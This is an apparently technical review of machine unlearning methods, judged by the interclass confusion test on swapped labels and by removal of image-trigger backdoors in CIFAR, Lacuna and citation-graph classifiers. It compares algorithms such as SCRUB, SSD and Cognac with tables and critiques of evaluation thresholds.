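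If the original model is certain that a swapped airplane is an automobile, $d(x)$ reduces to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the new model gives to "automobile". Lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.01 raises $d(x)$ from 0.7 to 4.6, and $d(x)$ has no upper limit. But $d(x)$ doesn't depend on whether the remaining probability goes to "airplane" or "bird", so the model has to learn the right answer from the retained airplanes.

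When Kurmanji and colleagues used the third term alone, the model also got worse on the retained data. Minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the deletion set, which pushes the model away from its old answers, and a pass over the retained data, which restores its performance there. It finishes with several more passes over the retained data. SCRUB+R, a variant for privacy, returns to an earlier checkpoint if the error on the deleted samples has become suspiciously high. This isn't necessary when the deleted samples have wrong labels, because the developer wants a high error on them.

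The other algorithms in the comparison work as follows:

- Fine-tuning trains the whole original model on the retained data for ten passes.
- NegGrad+ gives its gradient ascent on the deletion set a much smaller weight than its training on the retained data.
- CF-k and EU-k change only the last block of layers here, and EU-k resets that block to its weights from pretraining instead of random ones.
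- Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, and adds less to those that matter most for the retained data.
- NTK forgetting (after the neural tangent kernel) treats the network as linear near its current weights and uses this approximation to calculate where retraining would have led.
- BadT, as in the 2024 study, imitates a random network on the deletion set.

### Results on CIFAR-5

The table gives the ResNet results on the 200 test images of airplanes and automobiles. The third column is calculated from the published pair errors. The last column uses the same ratio as the earlier worked example, with the original model at 100% and the retrained model at 0%.

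| Model | Airplanes and automobiles confused | Assigned to other classes | Pair error | Avoidable confusion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0 | 20 | 56.0% | 100% |
| Retrained | 18.3 | 30 | 24.0% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | 18 | 19.0% | 2% |
| BadT | 27.0 | 68 | 47.3% | 12% |
| NTK | 52.0 | 23 | 37.5% | 46% |
| EU-k | 63.3 | 31 | 47.0% | 61% |
| NegGrad+ | 69.0 | 26 | 47.5% | 69% |
| Fisher | 79.0 | 24 | 51.5% | 82% |
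| Fine-tuning | 79.3 | 25 | 52.0% | 83% |
| CF-k | 85.3 | 24 | 54.8% | 91% |

Three runs are too few to separate SCRUB from retraining, since their standard deviations are 7.5 and 4.2 mistakes. The gap of 32 mistakes between SCRUB and NTK is much more convincing. CF-k is hardly distinguishable from no unlearning. Results on All-CNN were similar, with 80.7 confusions for the original model, 11.3 for the retrained one, 18.0 for SCRUB and 54.3 for NTK. On ResNet, SCRUB had a lower pair error than retraining, but on All-CNN it had a higher one (26% against 19%), so its apparent advantage over retraining is probably due to chance.

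Some of SCRUB's lead over fine-tuning may come from its settings, which the researchers adjusted to get a high error on the deletion set without hurting accuracy elsewhere, whereas fine-tuning ran with fixed settings. They tuned NegGrad+ the same way as SCRUB, though, and it still left 69% of the avoidable confusion.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* had already found that Fisher forgetting did badly at deleting a whole class. The original model correctly classified 97.6% of unseen images from that class, and the model produced by Fisher forgetting correctly classified 98.0%. Fisher forgetting took 142 seconds, while retraining took less than 10.

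### Where BadT's mistakes went

BadT has the second-best targeted error, not far behind SCRUB. But it assigned 68 of the 200 images to one of the other three classes, more than twice as many as the retrained model did, so its pair error is about twice as high. It even misclassified 6% of the retained airplanes and automobiles, which it had just trained on, but it almost never mistook one for the other.

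BadT's design probably explains this. A random network can't recognize airplanes, so copying its outputs trains the model to treat a swapped airplane as if it could belong to almost any class. The model loses the planted link to "automobile", but it now misclassifies many airplanes as birds, cats or deer.

### Faces and larger datasets

The appendix adds Lacuna-5 and two larger versions, Lacuna-10 and CIFAR-10, each with all ten classes. These are the numbers of test images that each model confused between the two classes, with ResNet first and All-CNN second:

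| Model | Lacuna-5 (of 200) | Lacuna-10 (of 200) | CIFAR-10 (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 108.0 / 105.7 | 46.0 / 56.3 | 356.0 / 348.7 |
| Retrained | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31.3 / 23.7 |
| SCRUB | 9.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 30.3 / 54.0 |
| EU-k | 43.7 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 53.0 / 63.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 56.7 / 12.7 | 8.3 / 4.7 | 46.0 / 44.0 |
| NTK | 43.3 / 35.7 | not run | not run |
| Fine-tuning | 63.7 / 39.7 | 15.7 / 9.0 | 255.0 / 223.7 |
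| CF-k | 81.7 / 82.7 | 27.7 / 31.3 | 267.3 / 294.0 |
| Fisher | 109.0 / 88.7 | not reported | not reported |

The larger experiments omit NTK because the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of training samples. The appendix gives no IC results for BadT.

SCRUB is first or close to first in every column, though EU-k did about as well on Lacuna-10. On CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, SCRUB confused 54 images and the retrained model confused 24, although SCRUB's error on the full test set was slightly lower (15.9% against 16.4%).

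In the same experiment, NegGrad+ confused 44 images, the fewest of any unlearning algorithm, but its pair error was 40%, worse than the original model's 30%. It misclassified about 800 images of airplanes and automobiles, more than 750 of them as something other than an airplane or automobile. EU-k's 3.7 confusions on Lacuna-5 are misleading for the same reason, since it made about 70 mistakes in total on the two celebrities. SCRUB's pair error on CIFAR-10 was 15% with both networks, very close to retraining.

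For ordinary deletions in the same study, SCRUB ran five to eight times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 and two to three times faster on Lacuna-10. Its main practical weakness is that it can be difficult to tune, as Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge. It also has no theoretical guarantee.

The sizes of the larger swaps are uncertain. The table captions list them as "2000-2000" for CIFAR-10 and "200-200" for Lacuna-10, which would be about half of each class. If so, the original models should have confused nearly half of the unseen images, as with the cats and dogs, but they confused about 18% on CIFAR-10 and 23% to 28% on Lacuna-10.

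The captions may give the total number of swaps for both classes, which would mean 1,000 swaps each way in CIFAR-10 and 100 in Lacuna-10. The published averages suggest this, because all 14 errors reported for the Lacuna-10 deletion set are multiples of a sixth of a percentage point. Averages over three runs must be such multiples if the deletion set has 200 images, but with 400 images about half of them would probably fall between those multiples. If the captions do give totals, these tests were easier than the CIFAR-5 one, and it is safer to compare algorithms within a column than across columns.

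### Why fine-tuning worked in one study and not in the other

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of *Towards Adversarial Evaluations*, six passes over the retained data reduced the number of confused cats and dogs to 251. This removed 91% of the avoidable confusion, although the passes trained only the last 50 of 110 layers. In the 2023 study, ten passes that trained the whole ResNet removed 17% of it on CIFAR-5 and 31% on CIFAR-10.

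The weaker result isn't explained by the number of layers changed, the number of passes, the learning rate or the choice of classes. It came from changing every layer. The 2023 study also used more passes than the earlier one, and its learning rate of 0.01 was within the earlier study's range of 0.005 to 0.01. Airplanes and automobiles look less alike than cats and dogs, so they should be easier to separate again.

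The amount of data may explain part of the CIFAR-5 result. CIFAR-5 has only 400 retained images, so ten passes in batches of 128, the size the researchers used for pretraining, would be about 40 updates. In the earlier study, six passes over 36,000 retained images in batches of 64 come to almost 3,400. But on the full CIFAR-10, fine-tuning in the 2023 study had close to 3,000 updates by the same calculation and still removed less than 40% of the avoidable confusion with either network. On Lacuna-10, which has about a tenth as many images, it removed 66% with one network and 84% with the other.

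What seems to matter more is how thoroughly the original model had memorised the wrong labels. The following figures are calculated from the two papers, again with ResNet before All-CNN for the 2023 experiments:

| Experiment | Swapped labels that the original model reproduced | Avoidable confusion removed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5 (2023 study) | 100% / 94% | 17% / 19% |
| CIFAR-10 (2023 study) | 100% / 100% | 31% / 38% |
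| Lacuna-5 (2023 study) | 96% / 80% | 41% / 62% |
| Lacuna-10 (2023 study) | 84% / 84% | 66% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10 (2022 preprint, last 50 layers, six passes) | 75% | 91% |

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes a model that already fits its retained data. With the standard training loss, each image pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives that class. If the probability is 0.7, the push is 0.3, but at 0.999 it is only 0.001, and another pass over the image changes almost nothing. The 2023 CIFAR-10 models had learned every retained image and every swapped one, so more training on the retained data had little effect. After fine-tuning, the ResNet still gave the wrong label to every swapped image. The Lacuna-10 models still got about 1% of their retained images wrong, so fine-tuning had errors to correct.

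Kurmanji and colleagues turned off data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that makes training images harder to memorise. They note that their original models overfitted more than a state-of-the-art CIFAR model would. The earlier experiments with CutMix and early stopping support the same explanation, because models that had memorised fewer swapped labels were easier to clean.

On CIFAR-10, CF-k and EU-k changed the same last block of the same ResNet, but CF-k left 267 images confused and EU-k only 53. The frozen layers must therefore have contained most of what the network needed to tell airplanes from automobiles. CF-k apparently did worse because it continued from the old weights of the last block. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since EU-k used the training settings for full retraining and may have run for longer.

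The effects of pretraining and network architecture remain open questions. All the models in the 2023 study were pretrained and those in the 2022 preprint were not, but neither study tested the effect of that difference. Pretraining could have made it easier for the networks to fit every label, right or wrong.

Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning can work on a ResNet-18 in only ten passes. De Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped between similar-looking classes, an error close to the one in the IC test. They augmented the images with random crops and flips, and gave each unlearning algorithm the full set of mislabeled samples. Ten passes of fine-tuning brought test accuracy very close to that of retraining. But they didn't count confusions between particular classes, so some could have remained without much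 effect on overall accuracy.

Fine-tuning did less well when the chance of a wrong label depended on the individual picture. SalUn was more reliable there, and so was training on the retained data plus the deleted images with random labels. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, random labelling came within about three percentage points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that a network learns this kind of mistake as part of its features, and that an algorithm has to actively disrupt it. This would also help explain why algorithms that train on the swapped samples did better than plain fine-tuning in 2023.

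### SCRUB in a 2025 version of the test

SCRUB lost its lead when Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, adapted the IC test to continual learning, where a model learns new classes in a series of tasks and can no longer go back to most of the old data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, shuffling the labels of some images in each task so that none kept its true class, and later used unlearning algorithms to remove the influence of exactly those images. If every task had two classes, as in most of their other CIFAR-10 experiments, the shuffle was the same as an IC swap.

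The model could store only 5,000 earlier images, which had to stand in for the retained data. Huang and colleagues tried each unlearning algorithm, except plain fine-tuning and their own UG-CLU, with five continual-learning methods. For each algorithm, they kept the combination whose outputs were closest to those of an ideal model trained without the wrong labels. UG-CLU adjusts its unlearning updates to change the model's outputs on the remaining data as little as possible. The first three columns below cover the swapped images and are averages over five trials. The third column is the remainder after the first two.

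| Algorithm | Still given the wrong label | Given the true label | Given some other label | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UG-CLU | 2.2% | 78.4% | 19.4% | 82.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 3.9% | 72.4% | 23.7% | 81.4% |
| SCRUB | 12.0% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| SalUn | 2.7% | 65.5% | 31.8% | 75.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.4% | 56.0% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.5% | 37.0% | 38.6% | 77.8% |

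SCRUB and NegGrad+ ended with the same overall accuracy, but SCRUB still predicted the wrong label it was meant to unlearn for three times as many images. In 2023, NegGrad+ had done worse than SCRUB in most settings. SalUn rarely predicted the swapped label but assigned almost a third of the swapped images to another wrong class, much as BadT did on CIFAR-5. Huang and colleagues attribute SalUn's misclassifications to its use of incorrect labels during unlearning.

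The result isn't strong evidence that SCRUB would lose the ordinary IC test. SCRUB relies on the retained data to repair the damage from each pass over the deletion set, and it had only a small sample of that data. Each algorithm was also paired with a different continual-learning method, so some of the differences may be due to that method. Huang and colleagues describe SCRUB as using a "bad teacher", which is how BadT works, so their version may not match the 2023 one. Fine-tuning again did badly, leaving about a quarter of the wrong labels in place.

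## When only some of the swapped samples are known

A developer who finds mislabelled pictures in a training set has usually found only some of them. The experiments described so far leave this problem out, because the unlearning algorithm received every swapped sample. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues ran the IC test with an incomplete list. They have in mind a developer who can't check a whole dataset but can inspect a random part of it carefully. The bad samples that turn up there are a random draw from all the bad samples. If the developer has found $d$ of $m$ swapped samples, the *known fraction* is

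$$\alpha = \frac{d}{m}.$$

Only those $d$ samples go into the deletion set. The other $m - d$ stay in the retained data with their wrong labels.

The setting also assumes that the developer doesn't know what kind of corruption this is. This is a strict assumption for the IC test, since anyone who looked through a few dozen swapped CIFAR-10 images would notice that they were all cats and dogs, and could then check the other cats and dogs by hand. Goel and colleagues exclude such tailored repairs because they want a procedure that works on any corruption, including ones that nobody recognises.

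### Retraining on data that still contain the error

In the CIFAR-10 version, 2,500 cats have the label "dog" and 2,500 dogs have the label "cat", while another 2,500 of each have the right label. After the developer deletes the known part, the share of wrong labels among the retained cats and dogs is

$$\frac{2{,}500\,(1-\alpha)}{2{,}500 + 2{,}500\,(1-\alpha)} = \frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

The last column below uses the earlier formula for how much a label reveals about which animal is in the picture:

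| Known fraction | Swapped images still in the data | Wrong labels among retained cats and dogs | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 47% | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 33% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 17% | 0.35 bits |
| 0.9 | 500 | 9% | 0.56 bits |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 1 bit |

If a developer finds half the swapped images and retrains without them, a third of the remaining cat and dog images still have the wrong label. The new model learns much of the same confusion. Producing a model indistinguishable from this one is no longer a sensible goal for unlearning, because the unlearned model would be just as confused.

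The earlier results on swap size suggest that retraining should work when about 90% of the swapped samples are known. The retained data then have a similar share of wrong labels to the data with only 10% of each class swapped, which produced no clear confusion on unseen samples.

Goel and colleagues therefore compare every algorithm with a model retrained without any of the swapped samples. An evaluator can train this model, but a developer with a partial list can't. They measure an algorithm by how small $\alpha$ can be while its corrected accuracy stays close to that of this reference, for example

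$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(U, \alpha) \ge 0.9 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(\text{retraining}, 1).$$

Corrected accuracy, as before, covers unseen samples of the confused pair. Retain accuracy, on the other classes, should not fall.

Retraining without the swapped samples produces a clean model only if the developer has a complete list of them. In that case, the only advantage of unlearning is that it takes less compute. If some are missing from the list, retraining can't produce a clean model, because those samples stay in the training data.

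### Swapped labels beside an image trigger

The main experiments swapped half of each class in the usual pairs, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The known fraction ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds. Goel and colleagues tested retraining, fine-tuning of the whole network (CF), BadT, SCRUB and SSD.

They ran the same algorithms on the backdoor described earlier, which pairs a few white pixels with a fixed label, this time with 500 poisoned training images. Corrected accuracy here is accuracy on unseen images to which the evaluator has added the white pixels.

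The paper shows corrected accuracy as curves, which come out as follows:

| Algorithm | Swapped labels | Image trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Improves steadily as the known fraction rises | No improvement below about 80% known |
| Fine-tuning | Better than SCRUB | Worse than SCRUB |
| SCRUB | Worse than fine-tuning | Better than fine-tuning, but still poor |
| BadT | Poor | Poor |
| SSD | No improvement over the original model | Recovers with 10% known |

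No algorithm dealt well with both corruptions when the developer knew 80% or less of the bad samples.

The curve for retraining on the trigger is flat because, even at 80% known, the 100 poisoned images that remain are enough to plant the backdoor from scratch. No clean image contradicts them. Correctly labelled cats do contradict the swapped images, so each swapped image the developer removes makes the model slightly more likely to give the right answer.

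This probably also explains why fine-tuning and SCRUB change places. Further training on the retained data weakens the confusion between cats and dogs but doesn't train the model to ignore the trigger. SCRUB pushes the model away from its old outputs on the poisoned images that the developer has found. But it also keeps the model close to its old outputs on the retained data, which now includes the swapped images that nobody has found.

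In the 2023 experiments, SCRUB had handled swapped labels far better than fine-tuning. The settings may explain part of the reversal. The 2024 study ran fine-tuning for 1,000 steps, or ten to eleven passes over the CIFAR-10 data, with the original training settings. SCRUB was unstable at the original learning rate, so the researchers used a smaller one for it.

Most algorithms left retain accuracy almost unchanged. The main exception was SSD, which lowered it on the trigger task by 8.9 percentage points in CIFAR-10 and 3.3 in CIFAR-100, averaged over all known fractions. On the swapped labels, SSD lowered it by 1.6 and 5.4 points without any unlearning benefit. SCRUB lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 with swapped labels, about twice as much as SSD, although Goel and colleagues write that the methods other than SSD maintain retain accuracy.

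SCRUB did much better on PCam, a poisoned medical dataset of tissue scans with two possible labels. With only two labels, moving a model away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one, whereas moving a CIFAR-10 model away from "dog" leaves nine other possible labels.

### Scoring small swaps

The researchers repeated both experiments with fewer bad samples. The trigger results hardly changed, even with only 100 poisoned images. Swapping the fewest labels caused no clear confusion on unseen samples, so by that measure even an algorithm that did nothing would have looked successful.

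However, unlearned models still gave many wrong answers on the swapped training images, especially when the known fraction was low, so Goel and colleagues recommend checking both. Checking the training images might also help a developer relabel them, since the model classified the poisoned training images correctly after SSD had removed the trigger.

### How SSD works, and why it fails on swapped labels

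Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, looks for weights that matter far more to the deletion set than to the rest of the data. For each weight $w_i$, it estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight, once on the deletion set and once on the retained data. The ratio of the two is the weight's relative importance:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{importance for the deletion set}}{\text{importance for the retained data}}.$$

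If $r_i$ is above a chosen threshold, SSD shrinks the weight in proportion:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{\lambda}{r_i}\, w_i.$$

The model is not trained further after its weights are scaled. With a threshold of 50 and $\lambda = 50$, a weight with a ratio of 800 is scaled to a sixteenth of its value, and a weight with a ratio of 40 is unchanged.

Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights that link the white pixels to the attacker's label, while interclass confusion is spread over many weights. To check, they plotted the ratios for both. With the trigger, a few weights had ratios of around 800, far above the rest, while the largest ratio with the swapped labels was below 200. This would explain why SSD needs only a small sample of poisoned images, since any of them can be used to identify the same few weights. It would also explain why SSD can't remove the confusion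 without damaging much else.

They say the histogram confirms their hypothesis, but it fits another explanation equally well. A poisoned network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so removing its response to the white pixels is enough to restore the right answer. A network trained on cats and dogs with half their labels swapped never learned to tell them apart, and shrinking weights can't add that ability, as the original IC paper predicted for algorithms that don't learn from the retained data. Testing SSD on a small swap would help to tell the explanations apart, since a network trained on one does learn the difference between cats and dogs. If SSD also failed there, the spread of the effect would be the more likely cause.

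SSD succeeded on the trigger with only some combinations of settings, but those worked at every known fraction. On the swapped labels, none of the 50 combinations beat the original model's corrected accuracy at any known fraction.

A 2026 algorithm, RELOAD, also selects individual weights, but nearly by the opposite rule. Newatia and colleagues designed it for developers who have already erased the deleted samples. The developer saves the gradient of the loss on all the training data when training ends, and later recovers the deletion set's gradient by subtraction:

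$$\nabla L(\text{deletion set}) = \nabla L(\text{all data}) - \nabla L(\text{retained data}).$$

RELOAD takes one step that increases the loss on the deletion set. It then gives new random values to the weights whose gradient on the deletion set is unusually small compared with their gradient on all the data, on the reasoning that these weights already fit the deleted samples well. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on the retained data.

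Newatia and colleagues run the IC test in the 2024 set-up and state that RELOAD corrects every kind of corruption they tried with less than 80% of the bad samples known. The result they show for 10% known is for a trigger on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. This is surprising because RELOAD's last stage trains the network on the 90 unidentified poisoned images. On a CIFAR-100 trigger, BadT did better than RELOAD but used much more computation, although BadT had done poorly on triggers in 2024.

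### Swapped labels in a graph

A developer with a partial list could try to use the known bad samples to find the others. Goel and colleagues point out that this gets harder when fewer samples are known, the data is more complicated or the corruption is less recognisable, and that results from learning theory suggest it may sometimes be impossible. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the developer may have a few hundred bad examples or fewer.

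The search is easier when the data form a graph. In a citation network, for instance, each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and papers mostly cite others on the same topic. A graph neural network classifies a paper by combining its features with those of its neighbours in each layer. In a two-layer network, a mislabelled paper can therefore affect papers up to two citations away.

Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, including Goel, ran the IC test itself on networks of this kind in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (2024). They used ten datasets and swapped the labels of 1.5% to 39% of the training nodes. In separate experiments, they added false edges between two classes.

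They also give a theorem about what the swap does inside the network. If a share $f$ of each class has swapped labels, the proof moves the average internal representation of each class by that share of the way towards the other, which leaves

$$(1 - 2f)$$

of the original distance between them. At $f = 0.5$ the averages coincide, which fits the coin-toss argument for swapping half the labels. But the theorem's final bound contains a factor of $1 - 1/L$ for a network with $L$ layers. For one layer this is zero, so the bound predicts no damage, even though the shift itself doesn't depend on the number of layers. The theorem is more useful as a sketch of the mechanism than as a measure of it.

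Their algorithm, Cognac, works in three stages:

1. Invert the features of the known bad nodes and see which nearby nodes' outputs change most.
2. Push the internal representations of those nearby nodes away from the bad nodes and towards their other neighbours.
3. Alternate gradient ascent on the wrong labels with ordinary training on the remaining nodes, using a separate learning rate for each.

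Cognac repeats the second and third stages several times. The table below gives accuracy on the two confused classes in Cora, a small citation network. GNNDelete and MEGU are existing graph unlearning algorithms.

| Model | 25% known | 100% known | 100% known, nodes kept in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Cognac | 67.8% | 69.3% | 77.2% |
| Third stage of Cognac alone | 58.8% | 54.3% | 63.7% |
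| SCRUB | 60.7% | 29.0% | 41.1% |
| GNNDelete | 50.2% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| MEGU | 33.4% | 32.1% | 41.2% |
| Trained on correct labels | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

SCRUB improved the original model when given a quarter of the swapped nodes, but made the model worse when given all of them. Kolipaka and colleagues think this happens because deleting a node also deletes its edges. A paper with the wrong topic label still has the right citations, which the model uses to classify neighbouring papers. When the algorithms removed only the label and features and kept the node, four of the five did better with the full list.

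Retraining without the swapped nodes has the same drawback, so it isn't the best possible outcome on a graph even when every swapped node is known. Kolipaka and colleagues therefore add a stronger reference called the oracle, a model trained on every node with correct labels. The last row of the table shows its results.

Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy when 5% of the swapped nodes were known, about 11 of 222 in Cora. The neighbours of a known bad node often belong to the same class, so the algorithm can find much of the damage from a few known nodes. CIFAR-10 has no such links between pictures, so the result is little evidence of whether 5% could ever be enough there.

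Two details make Cognac's lead less certain. With a different type of graph network on Cora, SCRUB did about as well as Cognac when 5% of the swapped samples were known. The researchers also chose each algorithm's settings from 100 trials, using validation accuracy on the confused classes and on the rest. A developer who doesn't know which classes are confused couldn't calculate these accuracies.

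### Correction without a list

Two papers from 2025 need no list of bad training samples. Neither runs the IC test.

The algorithm in *Subtract the Corruption* is for a developer who knows the type of corruption but no longer has the training data. The developer corrupts some new images in the same way, briefly trains the model on them to make the problem worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

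$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,(w_{\text{worse}} - w).$$

Adding and subtracting weight changes like this is called task arithmetic. The researchers tested it on random wrong labels, on a trigger and on labels changed from one class to another by a fixed rule. An IC swap would be a special case of such a rule, in which two classes exchange labels.

With 40% fixed-rule noise on CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, from 83.1% to 95.5%. A model trained on the clean samples alone reached 98.4%, so the method closed about 81% of the gap. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.8%, against 88.7% for the clean model, closing 37% of the gap. The ResNet-18 result is a better guide to how the method might do on the IC test, because the original IC experiments and the 2024 ones also trained their networks from scratch.

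Fine-tuning on a few correctly labelled images did about as well on the fixed-rule noise, reaching 96.4% and 80.0%. With CLIP, however, subtraction removed the trigger, while fine-tuning left it working almost every time. This matches the 2024 finding that fine-tuning helps with wrong labels but not with a trigger. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, and fine-tuning on correct labels raised it to 71.6%.

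Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *COLUR*, let the algorithm look for the bad labels itself. They start with a working model that someone has trained further on noisy data, and keep a copy from before the damage as a "teacher". If the teacher and the damaged model confidently give different answers for an image, the algorithm treats its label as probably wrong. It measures their joint confidence by the geometric mean, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give

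$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.85.$$

The algorithm uses gradient ascent to unlearn the damaged model's answers on these images. It then trains both models on images where they agree, and on blends of uncertain images with confident ones. On CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels randomly wrong, the algorithm raised accuracy from 79.3% to 87.7%, while the best of nine existing methods for noisy labels reached 85.2%. With three-quarters wrong, it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 84.1%.

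COLUR requires a good earlier model, which the IC test does not provide because its original model trains on the swapped labels from the start. To include COLUR, an evaluator would first have to train a clean model and then continue training it on the swapped data.

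## What a pass or a fail shows

Researchers can use IC scores to rank unlearning algorithms against each other and against retraining. It's harder to say whether a particular score is good enough, or what a good score proves.

### There is no agreed pass mark

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* does not set a passing score. It suggests only that a model should beat a randomly initialised network, which can't be a requirement because even the retrained models don't always do so. On unseen images, they barely beat it for cats and dogs (9.2% against 10%) and do much worse for maples and oaks (15.5% against 1%).

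Later results suggest that scoring below the random level isn't sufficient either, though this is an inference, not a published objection. The random level depends on the number of classes and ignores how similar the two confused classes look. In the 2023 CIFAR-10 experiment by Kurmanji and colleagues, the original ResNet confused 356 of 2,000 unseen airplanes and automobiles, and the retrained model confused about 31. A model that confused 199 would be below the 10% random level but would still have just over half of the original model's excess confusion relative to the retrained one.

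The threshold that Goel and colleagues suggested in 2024, 90% of the clean retrained model's corrected accuracy, is also lenient. In the earlier paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, the published error rates imply that the retrained model classified about 79% of unseen cats and dogs correctly, so the threshold would be about 71%. The unlearned model reached about 74% after thirty passes of fine-tuning on the last 10 layers. It would pass, even though it still confused 335 of the 2,000 images and a fifth of the avoidable confusion remained.

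A more defensible threshold would come from several models retrained with different seeds and training procedures. An algorithm would fail if its models regularly confused more images than any of these. Models retrained with the four procedures that Goel and colleagues tried in 2022 confused 9% to 11% of unseen cats and dogs, so the model with 50 fine-tuned layers, at 11.5%, would narrowly fail. CIFAR-100 has only 200 test images of the pair, too few for such a threshold to be reliable.

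### A pass is necessary but not sufficient

The IC paper states that an algorithm said to handle arbitrary deletions must pass the test, but that passing "alone cannot guarantee perfect unlearning". Whether passing is necessary depends on which reference models are allowed, as the always-"cat" classifier showed. Passing is not sufficient because the test measures only one planted mistake, and only in the model's outputs.

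The paper doesn't discuss an algorithm that puts the right labels back on the swapped images and trains on them again. The network would then learn from 8,000 correctly labelled cats and dogs, while the retrained model had 4,000. It would probably confuse cats and dogs less often than the retrained model does, on both the swapped and the unseen images. It would therefore pass by targeted error, even though it still depends on every image it was supposed to forget.

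The membership inference version would probably miss this too, because it flags unusually high "dog" probabilities, and after the relabelling the swapped cats would have unusually low ones. An evaluator could fix this by also trying a threshold that flags unusually low probabilities.

The relabelled model may satisfy a developer who only wants a working classifier, but it would not satisfy someone who asked for their pictures to be removed.

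A pass can also mislead about a network's features, because the test can reveal little about the early layers. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a harder choice of deletion set. They delete classes that resemble the ones in the tasks for which people will later reuse the features, rather than random classes, because leftover information matters most in those tasks.

A clear fail is easier to use than a pass. It may come from leftover information, missing knowledge or damage, but in each case the unlearned model behaves differently from a competently retrained one. That is enough to reject a claim that the two are indistinguishable.

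### Repair can look like forgetting

The retained data still contain thousands of correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Any algorithm that trains on them teaches the network to tell the two apart, which lowers the score even if traces of the swapped pictures remain.

The IC paper treats this as a feature of the problem and supports that view with a small example. Two classes can be separated by a straight line, but half the samples of each are mislabelled. A large network can memorise all these labels and reach nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, but it will get only about 50% of new samples right, because the labels are effectively random. Deleting the mislabelled half leaves a smaller dataset with correct labels, and a model retrained on it should do much better than 50%. A good unlearned model has to match the retrained model's accuracy, which it can't do by erasing alone.

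This answers part of the objection. If the goal is to match a retrained model, an evaluator can't dismiss learning from the retained data as cheating. But while the example shows that an algorithm must learn to pass, it doesn't show that an algorithm that passes has erased anything.

In the 2023 CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning reduced the ResNet's confusion on unseen images, but the model still gave every swapped image its wrong label. Only the separate score on the swapped samples shows that this repair came with no visible forgetting.

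*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) deliberately uses accuracy on unseen data to measure both removal and the model's usefulness. In its experiment, an attacker flips some labels between classes, which lowers accuracy on particular classes, and the unlearning methods try to correct this damage. Accuracy on unseen data is a sensible measure for that kind of correction, but a poor one for deletion. None of the methods removed the damage completely.

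Neither IC paper includes a control that would separate repair from forgetting, but an evaluator could add one:

1. Train a network on the eight other classes only, so that it has never seen a cat or a dog under any label.
2. Give it the same training on the retained data that the unlearning algorithm gives the original model.
3. Compare the targeted errors of the two.

If the unlearned model still confuses more cats and dogs than the control does, the swapped labels are the likely reason. If the two score the same, the retained data are enough to explain the result. The comparison would require one extra training run, and it would be imperfect because the original model also learned something useful from the cats and dogs, such as how they differ from trucks.

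### Moving away from the wrong label can be enough

An algorithm may also find the right answer without learning anything new. Suppose the original model gives a swapped cat a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for everything else together. The algorithm makes "dog" fifty times less likely relative to the other classes, and changes nothing else. After rescaling, the probabilities are

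$$\text{cat} = \frac{0.08}{0.018 + 0.08 + 0.02} \approx 0.68, \qquad \text{dog} \approx 0.15.$$

The model now answers "cat", simply because that was its second choice.

Nobody seems to have tested this objection directly on the IC test. The best evidence is by analogy with the image-trigger experiment on PCam, where the scans have only two possible labels. Goel and colleagues had predicted that SCRUB would succeed there for this reason. SCRUB improved substantially even when the developer had identified few of the poisoned scans, while retraining, fine-tuning and BadT performed poorly until the developer had identified most of them. The comparison with SCRUB's poor result on the CIFAR-10 trigger is confounded because the two experiments also used different networks.

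The cat–dog test lies between these cases. It has ten labels, but only two are plausible for most of the swapped pictures. In the continual-learning experiment by Huang and colleagues, gradient ascent moved 56% of the swapped images to their true label and 40% to a different wrong one. Pushing a model away from its old answers therefore corrects enough labels to make an algorithm look better than it is, but leaves enough mistakes for pair error to detect the problem.

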